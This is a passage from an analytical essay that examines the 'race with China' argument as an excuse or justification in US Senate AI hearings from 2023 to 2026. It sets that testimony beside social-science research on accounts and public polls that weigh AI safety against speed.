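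Leach found three shared understandings: that AI promises tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's values and interests, which Leach calls "AI nationalism". Inevitability is the premise of "it will be built anyway", and AI nationalism helps support "better us than them".

The clearest case of a senator taking up a witness's idea concerns AI's benefits. At the first hearing, in May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the company's tools might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that current systems couldn't yet do so. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's caveat. Leach found that senators often dropped the qualifications in industry testimony.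 They could do the same with a race claim, for example by saying that a rule will slow American companies when the witness said only that it could.

For the other two understandings, Leach's examples are weaker evidence of influence, because the senators spoke first. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer Nvidia, told the third hearing that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", but Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first. Also at the first hearing, Senator Chris Coons warned that China wanted its AI to reinforce the values of the Communist Party. Leach presents him as taking up a connection that industry had made. But the witnesses Leach quotes on China and on preserving the American lead, Rijul Gupta of the company DeepMedia and Dally, are listed as witnesses only at later hearings. Coons may have heard the idea from companies in private, or he and the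 companies may have drawn on the same news coverage. Leach's study shows that senators and executives shared these beliefs, but it can't establish who influenced whom.

A senator could accept that AI is inevitable and still want oversight of AI companies. Blumenthal dismissed a proposed pause in AI development, saying "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers. Leach takes these remarks as proof that belief in inevitability ruled out slowing the technology. It did rule out a pause for Blumenthal, but his complaint about the shortage of law enforcers is an argument for more enforcement.

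One coder identified the themes, and another reader might group the passages differently. Leach also writes as a critic of the industry, holding that AI models copy and predict rather than learn, and judges the beliefs by calling them "misunderstandings" in the title. This matters less here than for Leach's own question, because senators could share a belief whether or not it was mistaken. A more serious problem is that Leach's account of the method gives 21 witnesses, while the findings give 16, of whom ten represented industry. Ten is a clear majority of 16 but slightly under half of 21, and the lower share would not support the statement that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry.

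### "Winning the AI Race", May 2025

On May 8, 2025, with the Senate now under Republican control, its Commerce Committee held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". The witnesses were Altman, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which runs data centers for AI, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. The journalist Lima-Strong (2025) published the whole exchange in *Transcript*.

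Before any witness spoke, the chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, said that "America has to beat China in the AI race". He added that China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, the date Lehane had given the White House in March. Cruz then described a choice between American entrepreneurial freedom and the "command and control policies of Europe", his example of what slows a country down. He complained that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported testing regimes and government guidance.

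In Cruz's hearing, speed was routine conduct that needed no account. A company was more likely to have to explain why it had asked for regulation. Altman, who had told the Senate two years earlier that he welcomed regulation, told one senator that he had grown more afraid of rules going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works".

Altman's written statement to Congress, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), suited its audience. He says that the future will be bright only if an American-led AI "prevails over an authoritarian one", though he never names China. He presents the need to lead as something Congress already believes: "Congress is right that the United States must lead the way." In a short paragraph on safety, he says that AGI will create new risks and that OpenAI tests its models relentlessly. He does not say that the race makes those risks harder to manage.

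#### Approval before release

Cruz asked Altman how harmful it would be "to winning the race for AI" if America copied the European Union and set up "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". Altman gave the hearing's best-known answer: "I think that would be disastrous."

In support, Altman said that AI needs computing power, algorithms and data, and that a country lacking any of them can't make the best models. He said customers would go elsewhere if American rules on training data were less competitive than other countries', or if American companies could not build infrastructure or the products people wanted. These are reasons to worry about copyright law and building permits, but they have little to do with government approval before release, which Cruz had asked about. Altman did not estimate how long approval would take.

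Altman later told Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, that European rules could leave users "some number of months" behind. Such a delay would not necessarily erase the American lead in language models over China, which Schmitt had heard estimated at two to six months. Altman was describing how late a finished product reaches customers, and a company waiting for approval can keep developing its next model. The delay would do more damage if the race were for customers, as Smith suggested when he said the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely. No senator asked whether prior approval would make the United States lose the race to develop models or the race for customers.

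The other witnesses agreed with Altman or made similar points. Smith said that approval requirements, including those set by states, "would really slow innovation". In the same question, Cruz had said that California's safety bill SB 1047 was "overwhelmingly defeated", and nobody corrected him. The state legislature had passed the bill, and the governor had vetoed it.

#### Standards as a way to go faster

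Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, accepted that the country was in a race but drew a different conclusion from it. She said America had to move fast or it would face "another Huawei", the Chinese telecommunications company whose equipment the US government came to regard as a security risk after many networks had installed it. She then asked the witnesses whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to set standards for AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025) records Altman's reply: "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Su, Intrator and Smith all said yes.

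Cantwell compared AI standards to the shared protocols of the internet, which had let engineers build faster, and Intrator agreed that a common vocabulary "allows for acceleration". By accepting the race claim, Cantwell could make a case for standards that a committee bent on winning could accept, rather than arguing that they were worth some delay. But her argument only supports standards that promise speed. It doesn't support a safety test that takes three months and finds nothing wrong, although such a test might be well worth having.

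Cruz later replied that "standards" was often a code word for regulations. Altman said he was nervous about setting standards too early but was fine with the government adopting standards that the industry had developed itself.

#### The other senators

Twenty-two senators spoke, and none denied that America should stay ahead of China. They differed in what they did with the idea.

| Senator | What the senator said or asked | Response to the race claim |
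|---|---|---|
| Tim Sheehy, Republican, Montana | Joked that he worried less about "Terminator and Skynet" with these executives at the wheel, then asked for five words on what they needed from government to win | States the claim and asks only how to win |
| Ted Budd, Republican, North Carolina | Called energy the key to the race and asked about slow permits | Takes the race as given |
| Cynthia Lummis, Republican, Wyoming | Put the American lead at about six months, asked Altman what a patchwork of state rules would do, then asked whether anyone disagreed with him | Supplies the claim and invites agreement |
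| Todd Young, Republican, Indiana | Called AI an issue of national security and suggested that other countries would set standards if America did not | Accepts the race and uses it to argue for light rules |
| Andy Kim, Democrat, New Jersey | Asked whether adoption abroad was the right way to think about the race | Questions what the race is, then asks how America is doing in it |
| Tammy Duckworth, Democrat, Illinois | Said that cuts to research would do harm America's enemies "could only dream of achieving" | Accepts the rivalry and turns it against the administration |
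| John Hickenlooper, Democrat, Colorado | Asked whether voluntary outside evaluations could help confirm companies' own tests | Asks about safety and leaves the claim alone |

The published transcript lists Young's questions under Cruz's name. Anyone who counted statements by speaker would credit Cruz with arguing for adopting standards minutes after he warned against them.

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, pressed Altman hardest on regulation itself. He asked whether self-regulation was enough, and Altman said no, "some policy is good". But Schatz had begun by saying nobody on his side of the room was proposing European-style approval, so he conceded the strongest measure before asking about weaker ones. He also said America needed to understand "what we're racing for", and his answer was American values. After one exchange on guardrails, he moved to labels for AI-generated content, then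 to payment for the authors whose work trains the models, and finished by inviting Altman and Smith to do "some cheerleading" about better government services.

Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who never mentioned the race, came closest to refusing the race claim. He told Altman that he was "very deeply worried" by the idea that government should wait and respond as problems emerged. Algorithms were already harming people who applied for mortgages and jobs, he said, and companies should have to find and remove such bias before deployment. Markey judged the companies by whether they treated people fairly, which made China's progress irrelevant. He gave Altman no reason to bring up China, and Altman agreed that algorithms could discriminate.

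Senators said little about catastrophe. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked Altman to address the "singularity", the idea that AI might improve itself at a pace people could not follow. Altman said that such tools would be "capable of things that we can't quite wrap our heads around" and called for "humility and some caution". Fetterman responded by comparing the witnesses to Edison. Altman's answer gave senators a reason to ask whether caution was compatible with a race, but none of them did.

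Witnesses used the race claim selectively. They raised international competition when the subject was prior approval, state laws, training data, permits or exports. When senators asked about protecting children, deepfakes, or data centers pushing up household electricity bills, the witnesses made promises or offered to look at legislation instead of citing competition with China. They may have judged that the claim would sound illegitimate there, since few voters would accept harm to a child for the sake of beating a rival. Or they may have had less to lose from rules on those subjects.

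The senators also did not question an inconsistency in OpenAI's case. In March, Lehane had treated DeepSeek's R1 model as a sign that the American lead was narrowing. When Cruz asked in May how big a deal DeepSeek had been, Altman said, "Not a huge deal." The two statements can be reconciled, because one strong model needn't change a close contest much. Still, a senator trying to find out how much delay America could tolerate would have wanted OpenAI to explain how they fit together. Cruz challenged none of the witnesses and, after the others had answered, asked about export rules.

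### When the questioner supplies the account

Poulson and colleagues' game warden gave the hunter an excuse by telling him to "remember" his tag. Cruz did something similar when he asked Altman about prior approval. He named the policy, called it heavy-handed, and specified losing the race as the harm to consider, so Altman only had to say how bad it would be. Altman did call vetting before release "disastrous," as reported, but he was agreeing with a committee chair who had set up the comparison and was asking about an especially burdensome version of the policy.

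Poulson and colleagues call such accounts cooperative because both parties help produce them. The term does not imply that the parties planned this beforehand. Cruz wanted support for a bill to loosen regulation, and Altman wanted fewer rules, so each had his own reason to complete the other's argument. At the end of the hearing, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" in which states could not issue comprehensive AI regulation. Altman said he wasn't sure what the phrase meant, but that a single federal approach with a light touch "sounds great to me".

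Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, asked the witnesses whether they thought that AI was a huge national security issue and that America needed to win. He described their response for the record as "Everybody nodding their head". He then asked whether they agreed that America was ahead. After Altman said it was, Sullivan asked what they needed from government to "maintain that lead and dominate this space".

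Sullivan had tried something similar seven years earlier, with less success. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to a joint hearing of the Senate's Judiciary and Commerce committees after reports that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Sullivan suggested that Zuckerberg could not have built such a company in China. Zuckerberg answered that China had some very strong internet companies. Sullivan said he was trying to help and that Zuckerberg was supposed to say yes.

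Sullivan offered a story about American freedom that would have presented Facebook, then under suspicion, as a national success. Zuckerberg instead made a race claim, which depended on Chinese companies being strong. He soon called them a strategic and competitive threat, and Sullivan moved on to another point. Elsewhere in the hearing, Zuckerberg argued that American companies would fall behind Chinese competitors unless they had room to innovate with sensitive features such as face recognition. A photographer also captured his notes, which included a prepared reply that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

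Zuckerberg's claim in 2018 was much the same as the one Altman made in 2025, but few senators wanted to hear it. They had called him to explain what had gone wrong when a consultancy obtained people's data, and China's progress had no bearing on that. In 2025 the Commerce Committee called its witnesses to ask how to win the race. Because the senators were asking different questions, and views of China had hardened in Washington between the hearings, the difference in reception doesn't show that senators had become more gullible or that Altman was the better advocate. A fair test would need a committee to ask an AI company about a specific harm and hear a race claim in reply.

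### The same premise, used against selling to China

By late 2025, witnesses and senators were citing the race to demand restrictions as well as to resist them. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified in December 2025 to a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee whose senior Democrat was Coons. *Statement for the Record* (Chhabra, 2025) contains a sentence that Cruz had used word for word when addressing companies in May: "The country that leads in AI will shape the 21st-century global order". Chhabra may have taken it from Cruz, or both may have used a stock phrase.

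Chhabra concluded that the United States should sell China fewer chips. He said China was investing heavily in energy, talent and computing power, and lagged meaningfully only in computing power. In 2024 it added more than 400 gigawatts of electricity generation, over ten times what America added. But the best American-designed AI chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and manufacturers produced perhaps a hundred times as many of them. Chhabra therefore called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

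Amodei had made the same export-control argument on the ChinaTalk podcast, but there he also expressed regret about racing. Senators could accept the argument without exempting Anthropic from anything. But accepting it would help Anthropic by keeping chips from its Chinese competitors, and chip companies such as Nvidia would bear most of the cost. Chhabra could point to one sacrifice by Anthropic, which in September 2025 had stopped serving companies anywhere in the world majority-owned by firms based in China or other restricted regions.

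A written statement can't show how senators received it, but the hearing's title, "Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership", already framed AI as a contest with China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the same theme the following month. There, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), testimony from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, promised to dispel myths that were leading policymakers toward "a losing path". Under titles like these, witnesses competed to say what racing required and did not debate whether to race.

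#### The Banking Committee in June 2026

On June 11, 2026, the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on AI whose title ended with "American Dominance". No developer of AI models testified. According to *AI and the American Dream* (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), the witnesses came from a technology trade association, two conservative research institutes and the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry. The senators stated the race claim themselves, without a chief executive's testimony to repeat.

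In remarks the committee published as *Chairman Scott Leads AI Hearing Focused on Affordability* (2026), Tim Scott of South Carolina, the Republican chair, said that America "cannot afford to let China or any other adversary gain a technological edge" and asked for solutions that would "mitigate major risks without hampering innovation or pushing it overseas". Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, went further, saying that no contest mattered more for America's future than beating China in AI, according to *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026).

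The Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026) gives the opening statement of Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat. She raised the race with China last, after electricity bills, the industry's debts and lost jobs. She said that China was "working feverishly" on AI, including weapons that it could turn against the United States, and used this to attack Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, wanted to sell chips to China and had declined her invitation to testify.

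Warren, too, helped a witness give an account. She asked David Feith, a former National Security Council official, how worried Americans should be about chips "falling into the wrong hands". He said "very worried" and gave military and commercial reasons, which she summed up as "bad, bad, bad". When she asked whether Congress should pass three bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, he said yes and congratulated her on their bipartisan support. She knew roughly what she would hear, because Feith (2026) had already told the senators in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* that he would concentrate on the importance of export controls.

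Su and Smith had said at the May 2025 hearing that America would win by getting the rest of the world to use its technology, which favored looser export rules. Feith shared that goal, but it was one of his reasons for opposing chip sales to China. He warned that Chinese companies with American chips would compete for the same foreign customers, so selling them the chips would lose the race that Smith had described.

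IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026) reported that lawmakers of both parties at the June hearing wanted stronger "safeguards" around AI to protect the American lead. The measures it described were export restrictions, which would not require American developers to test a model before releasing it or to build the next one more slowly. Lawmakers remained divided over rules for American companies, and several Republicans argued that restricting them too aggressively could help their Chinese competitors. Warren wanted to regulate and tax the industry at home, but she defended those proposals by pointing to their benefits for workers and households, and brought up China only when arguing about chips.

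#### Huang before the senators

Huang appeared before the committee on December 3, 2026. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott's opening statement, which makes the race claim as strongly as any company has. Scott said that America was in a global race, that there would be a winner, and that "losing this race is not an option". He concluded that a company at the center of the race owed the country more obedience. "Profit will never come before patriotism", he said, and he asked whether "supposedly American companies" could handle the nation's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight".

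Nvidia had made its own race claim. As Cruz put it in 2025, the company argued that America should want its chips everywhere, even in China. Warren rejected that argument. She accused Huang of lying to justify the sales, and said she had not met a single American of either party who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. Her charge against Nvidia rested on the same national loyalty that other executives had invoked to defend their companies.

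The committee also asked about past smuggling of Nvidia's chips into China. In June, Warren had said that Huang claimed there was no evidence of chips being diverted. At the hearing, however, Huang told Senator Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. Touchberry (2026), in *Huang faces bipartisan criticism for claiming ignorance on China chip exports*, described him as blaming bad actors in a complicated supply chain. This explanation combines two of Scott and Lyman's excuses, scapegoating and a plea of ignorance. Senators of both parties rejected it.

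## Experiments and surveys on which explanations people accept

Senators of both parties rejected Huang's account of the smuggled chips, but the transcript doesn't show why. They may have disliked the plea of ignorance, the attempt to blame others, or Huang himself. An experimenter can vary one of these while holding the others fixed. Most experiments on accounts concern misconduct between individuals, managers' decisions or politicians' votes, so applying their results to an AI company takes some guesswork.

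### Accounts that make things worse

Hunter and McClelland (1991), in *Honoring Accounts for Sexual Harassment*, measured how much an offender's words change other people's judgment of what he did. They mailed questionnaires to a random sample of 300 students at Grinnell College, a small liberal arts college in the American Midwest, and received 231 usable responses. Each student read ten short stories in which a male student made an advance to a female student, and rated each offense on a 15-point scale from "extremely trivial" to "extremely serious". A computer built every story from randomly chosen parts, including what the man did, how the woman reacted and what he said afterwards. Because the parts varied independently, Hunter and McClelland could estimate how much each one affected the rating.

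The table gives the average effect of each type of account, compared with stories in which the man said nothing.

| What the man offered | Example | Change in rated seriousness |
|---|---|---|
| An apology | "I'm sorry; I shouldn't have done that." | −1.83 points |
| An excuse that blames his own mistake or weakness | "I guess I misunderstood you." | −0.69 |
| An excuse that blames someone or something else | "The guys dared me to do it." | +0.58 (not statistically significant) |
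| A justification | "You know you want it, so relax and enjoy it." | +1.30 |

The man's account had almost as much influence as his physical behavior, scoring 0.42 against 0.46 on a standardized measure. Women rated the incidents as somewhat more serious than men did, but both sexes ranked the four types of account in the same order.

Two of the individual accounts resemble race claims, and both left the speaker worse off than saying nothing. A man who says "The guys dared me to do it" blames pressure from others, as a company does when it says it cannot stop alone, and this account raised the rating by 0.95 points. "Everyone else does it" raised it by 0.89. Hunter and McClelland treat the second account as a justification, whereas Felson and Ribner, in *An Attributional Approach to Accounts and Sanctions for Criminal Violence*, class it as an excuse because the speaker denies that he was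 the real cause.

Hunter and McClelland had expected people to be less willing to accept excuses that blame others. Someone who blames his friends, unlike someone who admits a lapse, does not imply that he will behave better in future. If the same holds for companies, people should be more willing to accept an executive's claim that competition is to blame when the executive also says what the company would do if competition eased, or backs a rule that binds its rivals too.

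The comparison with AI has limits. The students were judging strangers on a campus where most people already considered such conduct wrong, so they were unlikely to accept a justification. A committee that thinks fast development is good starts from the opposite assumption. The harassment also benefited only the offender, whereas a company that says "better us than them" claims to be protecting the public. Rating an act as less serious isn't quite the same as honoring an account of it, since a reader can do so and still want the offender punished.

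### How the gravity of the harm matters

Scott and Lyman's example of the turtle and the baby implies that an account becomes less acceptable as the harm grows. In *The Honoring of Accounts* (1974), Philip Blumstein and colleagues tested accounts for small offenses. Blumstein's team found, according to Felson and Ribner, that the type of account predicted people's judgments of an offender better than the nature of the offense did. People were also more willing to honor an account when they thought the offender was penitent.

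Felson and Ribner used the records of 226 men who were in New York State prisons in 1977 for assault, manslaughter or murder to compare each man's account with his sentence, measured as a share of the legal maximum. More than half of the men offered a justification, such as self-defense or a quarrel with the victim. Another 19 percent made an excuse, 17 percent denied their guilt, and 14 percent admitted it without explanation. Judges had given the harshest sentences to the men who denied guilt and the lightest to those who admitted it without explanation.

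The effect was small. Accounts explained 8 percent of the variation in maximum sentences, and about 5 percent after Felson and Ribner controlled for the type of crime, earlier arrests and the number of blows. For minimum sentences, the effect was not statistically significant after those adjustments. They concluded that accounts matter less for grave offenses than for minor ones, though their data included no minor offenses.

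Their sample also leaves out the accounts that worked best. A man who persuades a jury that he killed in self-defense is acquitted, so his plea never enters a study of prisoners. Similarly, legislators who accept the race claim may decline to treat racing as an offense at all. The prison records show how little an account helps after a conviction, a stage most race claims don't reach.

The gravity of the harm should therefore affect a race claim in two ways. The more an audience worries about catastrophe, the less it should care how a company words its excuse, and the companies' own warnings have raised that worry. But the race claim also introduces a second grave harm, the rival's victory, to weigh against the first. A listener who fears both may accept an account they would reject if they considered only the catastrophe, much as jurors accept a killing in self-defense. The claim should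 be most persuasive to an audience that sees China's victory as a disaster and AI as an ordinary product with some faults. That describes the Commerce Committee in May 2025 fairly well.

### Excuses for managers, justifications for politicians

In research on workplaces, Shaw, Wild and Colquitt's *To justify or excuse?* (2003), a meta-analysis combining 54 independent samples from earlier studies, found that explanations strongly affected whether people thought they had been treated fairly and how they behaved afterwards. Excuses helped more than justifications, and both helped more after bad outcomes than after good ones. The reactions counted in the meta-analysis ranged from working harder to theft, complaints and quitting, according to Bobocel and Zdaniuk's review of this research, *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?* (2005).

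Experiments about politicians suggest the opposite. McGraw's *Managing Blame* (1991) examined how satisfied people were with public officials' excuses and justifications, and how these affected their opinion of the official. Robison's *Can Elites Escape Blame by Explaining Themselves?* (2021) reports that McGraw found justifications tended to do better than excuses or denials. *Pass the buck or the buck stops here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2021) similarly found that elected executives in a crisis kept more public support by accepting blame than by shifting it.

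The difference may come from what people expect of the speaker. An employee who has lost a bonus can believe that the manager had no choice. Voters elect politicians to make choices, so a politician who claims to have had none is admitting another failing. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe an experiment in which participants imagined a manager refusing their request. When the manager shifted responsibility to others, participants found the manager friendlier but a worse leader.

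AI executives resemble both managers and politicians. Saying "We cannot stop alone" may win sympathy from listeners who see an ordinary firm under market pressure. But the same executive is asking legislators to trust the company with a technology it calls dangerous, while implying that the company cannot control its own pace. On this evidence, executives should cite competition if they want sympathy, but if they want authority they should say that racing is right and take responsibility for it.

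Studies of customers disagree about which type of explanation works better. *Explanations*, an experiment on how firms respond to service failures, found that apologies and excuses satisfied customers more than justifications or "referential accounts", but only when customers thought the explanation was good. A referential account offers a more favorable standard for judging the event, as "better us than them" does by comparing the company with China. Bobocel and Zdaniuk review a study of replies to complaint letters, which found that customers reacted better when companies accepted responsibility, by apologizing or justifying their actions, than when they made excuses.

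Customers in that study responded best to an apology combined with a justification. Anthropic comes close to this in its constitution, where it accepts full responsibility and says that a wiser civilization would be more cautious. But apologies probably work because they normally imply that the speaker will stop, and a company that expresses regret about racing while continuing to race doesn't offer that.

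Bobocel and Zdaniuk suggest that timing might explain some of the conflicting results. While people are still deciding whether anything wrong has happened, a justification may work best because it can persuade them that nothing has. When they are looking for someone to blame, an excuse may work better, and once they have decided who is to blame, perhaps only an apology will help. Nobody had tested this sequence when they proposed it. If they are right, companies would do well to use the race as a justification before anything goes wrong, and would be unwise to bring it up after an incident such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

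In 1994 the management scholar Kimberly Elsbach published a study comparing the accounts that spokespeople for California's cattle industry gave in response to a series of controversies. Acknowledging a problem protected the industry's legitimacy better than denying it, and pointing to widely accepted practices worked better than technical arguments. An AI company following this example would admit that its product is dangerous and point to outside inspection or a legal duty. Lehane's submission to the White House makes no such admission, so it would be the weaker account for an audience that is already worried.

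### Poor explanations and suspected motives

A bad explanation can leave the speaker worse off than saying nothing. Bobocel and Zdaniuk cite an experiment in which observers thought a diversity policy less fair after hearing an inadequate excuse for it than after hearing none. In another, people who received bad news with a polite message or an apology, but no reasons, were more likely to suspect manipulation than people who got the news alone. Managers did better when they gave detailed reasons and showed concern for the person affected. Shapiro (1991), in *The Effects of Explanations on Negative Reactions to Deceit*, told participants that someone had deceived them. How much an explanation softened their reaction depended on its type, how adequate it seemed, how honest they thought the explainer was and how badly the deceit had hurt them.

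"What about China?" gives no detail. It should persuade listeners who can supply the missing premises and seem evasive to those who can't. Altman's answer about prior approval, which included no estimate of the delay, would probably have been less persuasive to an audience that did not already agree with him.

Trust in the speaker also matters. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe a survey at a hospital that was giving its nurses more authority. Nurses were more likely to believe management's reasons if they already trusted management, and if their coworkers believed the reasons too. The survey can't rule out that the nurses who trusted management simply had managers who gave better reasons. Legislators may also be influenced by their colleagues, which could help explain why so many senators at one hearing accepted the same premise.

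Robison tested what happens when someone challenges the speaker's motives. In three preregistered experiments, Americans recruited online read about politicians who had done something unpopular and rated them from 0 to 10. One invented legislator voted to cut school funding in their own district, and another cast the deciding vote for higher electricity prices. The third experiment used two real senators who had changed position, Kirsten Gillibrand on gun control and Bob Corker on tax cuts. Some participants read only what the politician had done, some also read a justification, and some read both plus a claim that the politician had acted for selfish reasons, such as pleasing donors.

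The justification raised ratings of the school-funding legislator and of Gillibrand, but made no clear difference for the other two. Adding the accusation lowered ratings in all four cases, compared with the justification alone. In three of them, the politician was rated lower than with no explanation from anyone. Accusations from credible sources did more damage in the experiments on invented legislators, but even a rival politician's accusation cancelled the benefit of the justification. Supporters of the politician's own party often turned against the politician too.

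Robison did not include a group that read the accusation without the justification, so the low ratings may come from the accusation alone and don't prove that explaining oneself backfires. Explaining did, however, give little protection once somebody had suggested that the motive was selfish.

AI companies are especially open to accusations of self-interest, because winning the race would also make them rich. In May 2025 no senator suggested to Altman that OpenAI's warnings about regulation helped its revenue, but Warren did accuse Huang of lying to justify profitable sales to China. Robison's evidence suggests that the race claim will be less persuasive when someone present makes such an accusation, even if the accuser is an obvious opponent. However, Robison did not test tech executives, who may not share politicians' reputation for self-interest.

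### How much Americans care about beating China

The results of polls asking Americans about the race itself depend heavily on how the polls define caring about it. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 79 percent of respondents in a 2025 national survey said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The survey was by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, founded to promote American competitiveness.

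RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that 72 percent of 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, but only 37 percent gave it a 10. When Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, 43 percent called American leadership extremely or very important. These results are compatible, but a company quoting the 72 percent and a critic quoting the 43 percent would seem to disagree about how much the public values American leadership.

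None of these questions asked respondents to give anything up. However, an Associated Press-NORC poll published in October 2026 did ask about competing with China alongside other goals. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Respondents could rate every goal highly, so the poll shows which goals they valued more but not what they would give up for them.

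Many Americans also doubt that the United States leads in AI, as executives and senators assume. Altman told the Commerce Committee that America was ahead, but Pew Research Center (2026) found that only 18 percent of men and 7 percent of women thought so, while 31 percent of men and 41 percent of women believed China was more advanced. In the Gallup survey, 22 percent said the United States was falling behind other countries and 12 percent said it was moving ahead, with the rest split between keeping pace and not knowing. A warning that some rule would "hand China the lead" may puzzle people who think China already has it. They might respond to a call to catch up, but no senator or executive in the May 2025 hearing framed the race that way.

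### What people choose when they must choose

The polls that come closest to testing the race claim make respondents pick between caution and speed. Most find a large majority for caution.

Vigers and Lall report that 80 percent wanted the government to keep its safety and data-security rules for AI, even if that slowed development. Only 9 percent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules, and 11 percent were unsure. Since 79 percent of the same sample wanted America to be ahead, at least 59 percent held both opinions. Like Cantwell, who asked for standards, they accepted that the race mattered but refused to give up safety rules for it.

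Two Fox News polls offer some evidence that citing competition with China wins no more support than citing innovation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes a May 2026 survey of 1,002 registered voters, in which 80 percent said regulation should put protecting the public first and 19 percent said promoting innovation. In a separate Fox News poll, about 8 in 10 voters chose careful development to manage risks, and about 2 in 10 chose rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China".

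The totals were similar, but the age groups differed. When the alternative to protecting the public was innovation, 88 percent of voters over 65 favored protection, compared with 66 percent of voters under 30. When the alternative was staying ahead of China, voters under 30 were more cautious than those over 65. Older voters may respond more to China and younger ones more to innovation. But the two questions also described caution differently, and each age group in a poll of this size contains few people.

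The results become closer when the question spells out what America might lose.

| Poll | What respondents had to choose or judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup and SCSP (Vigers and Lall) | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules | 80% to 9% for rules |
| Fox News, May 2026 (Balara) | Protect the public, or promote innovation | 80% to 19% for protection |
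| Fox News, separate poll | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% for care |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Whether to have stricter rules even if China may take the lead | A majority for stricter rules |
| Politico, September 2026 (Goddard) | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk from AI | Split |

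Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that most voters would accept stricter rules even at the risk of losing the lead, though Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's finding that respondents were split over slowing down and potentially falling behind. Politico asked about slowing down, while Change Research asked about rules, which people may like more than delay. Someone can also support a rule because they believe it has no drawbacks.

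In the Politico poll, respondents split over slowing down, even though 63 percent said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. If people judged an account only by how serious the harm could be, they should have favored slowing down by a wide margin. The split suggests that many people weigh the danger of AI against the danger of losing to another country. Trump's voters were especially likely to put the lead first. Trump had argued against a slowdown because of China, so they may have taken the view from him, or supported him partly because they already held it.

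General worry about AI is too common to explain why people divide. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In the Gallup survey, 56 percent of people who preferred speed trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair decisions, compared with 30 percent of those who preferred rules. Some supporters of speed may therefore think AI is safe enough to build quickly whatever China does. Counting them as accepting the race claim would overstate its appeal.

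### Sponsors and alternatives

A pollster can also change the result by changing the alternative to the cautious option. In *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors regulation, offered voters pairs of policies. Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78 percent to 8, and beat a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66 percent to 21. The description of the standards said they would address extreme risks such as AI creating bioweapons or escaping human control, while the option without regulation placed all responsibility on users. Few people would choose an option described that way, and it might have done better in words a company might use, such as "letting American innovators compete."

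The institute had earlier given TIME a poll on the AI race, in which 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over racing ahead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a similar ranking from a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition representing actors, musicians and writers, whose work AI companies use for training. Sponsors with an interest in the answer deserve some suspicion, but Fox News and Gallup found majorities at least as large, and SCSP had more reason than most sponsors to hope for enthusiasm about competition.

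America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling effort, came closest to measuring the effect of the race claim. It asked people how quickly the country should develop AI, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and asked again. The project reports that 33 percent then preferred policies to develop AI as quickly as possible, a "14% increase". This probably means 14 percentage points, up from 19 percent.

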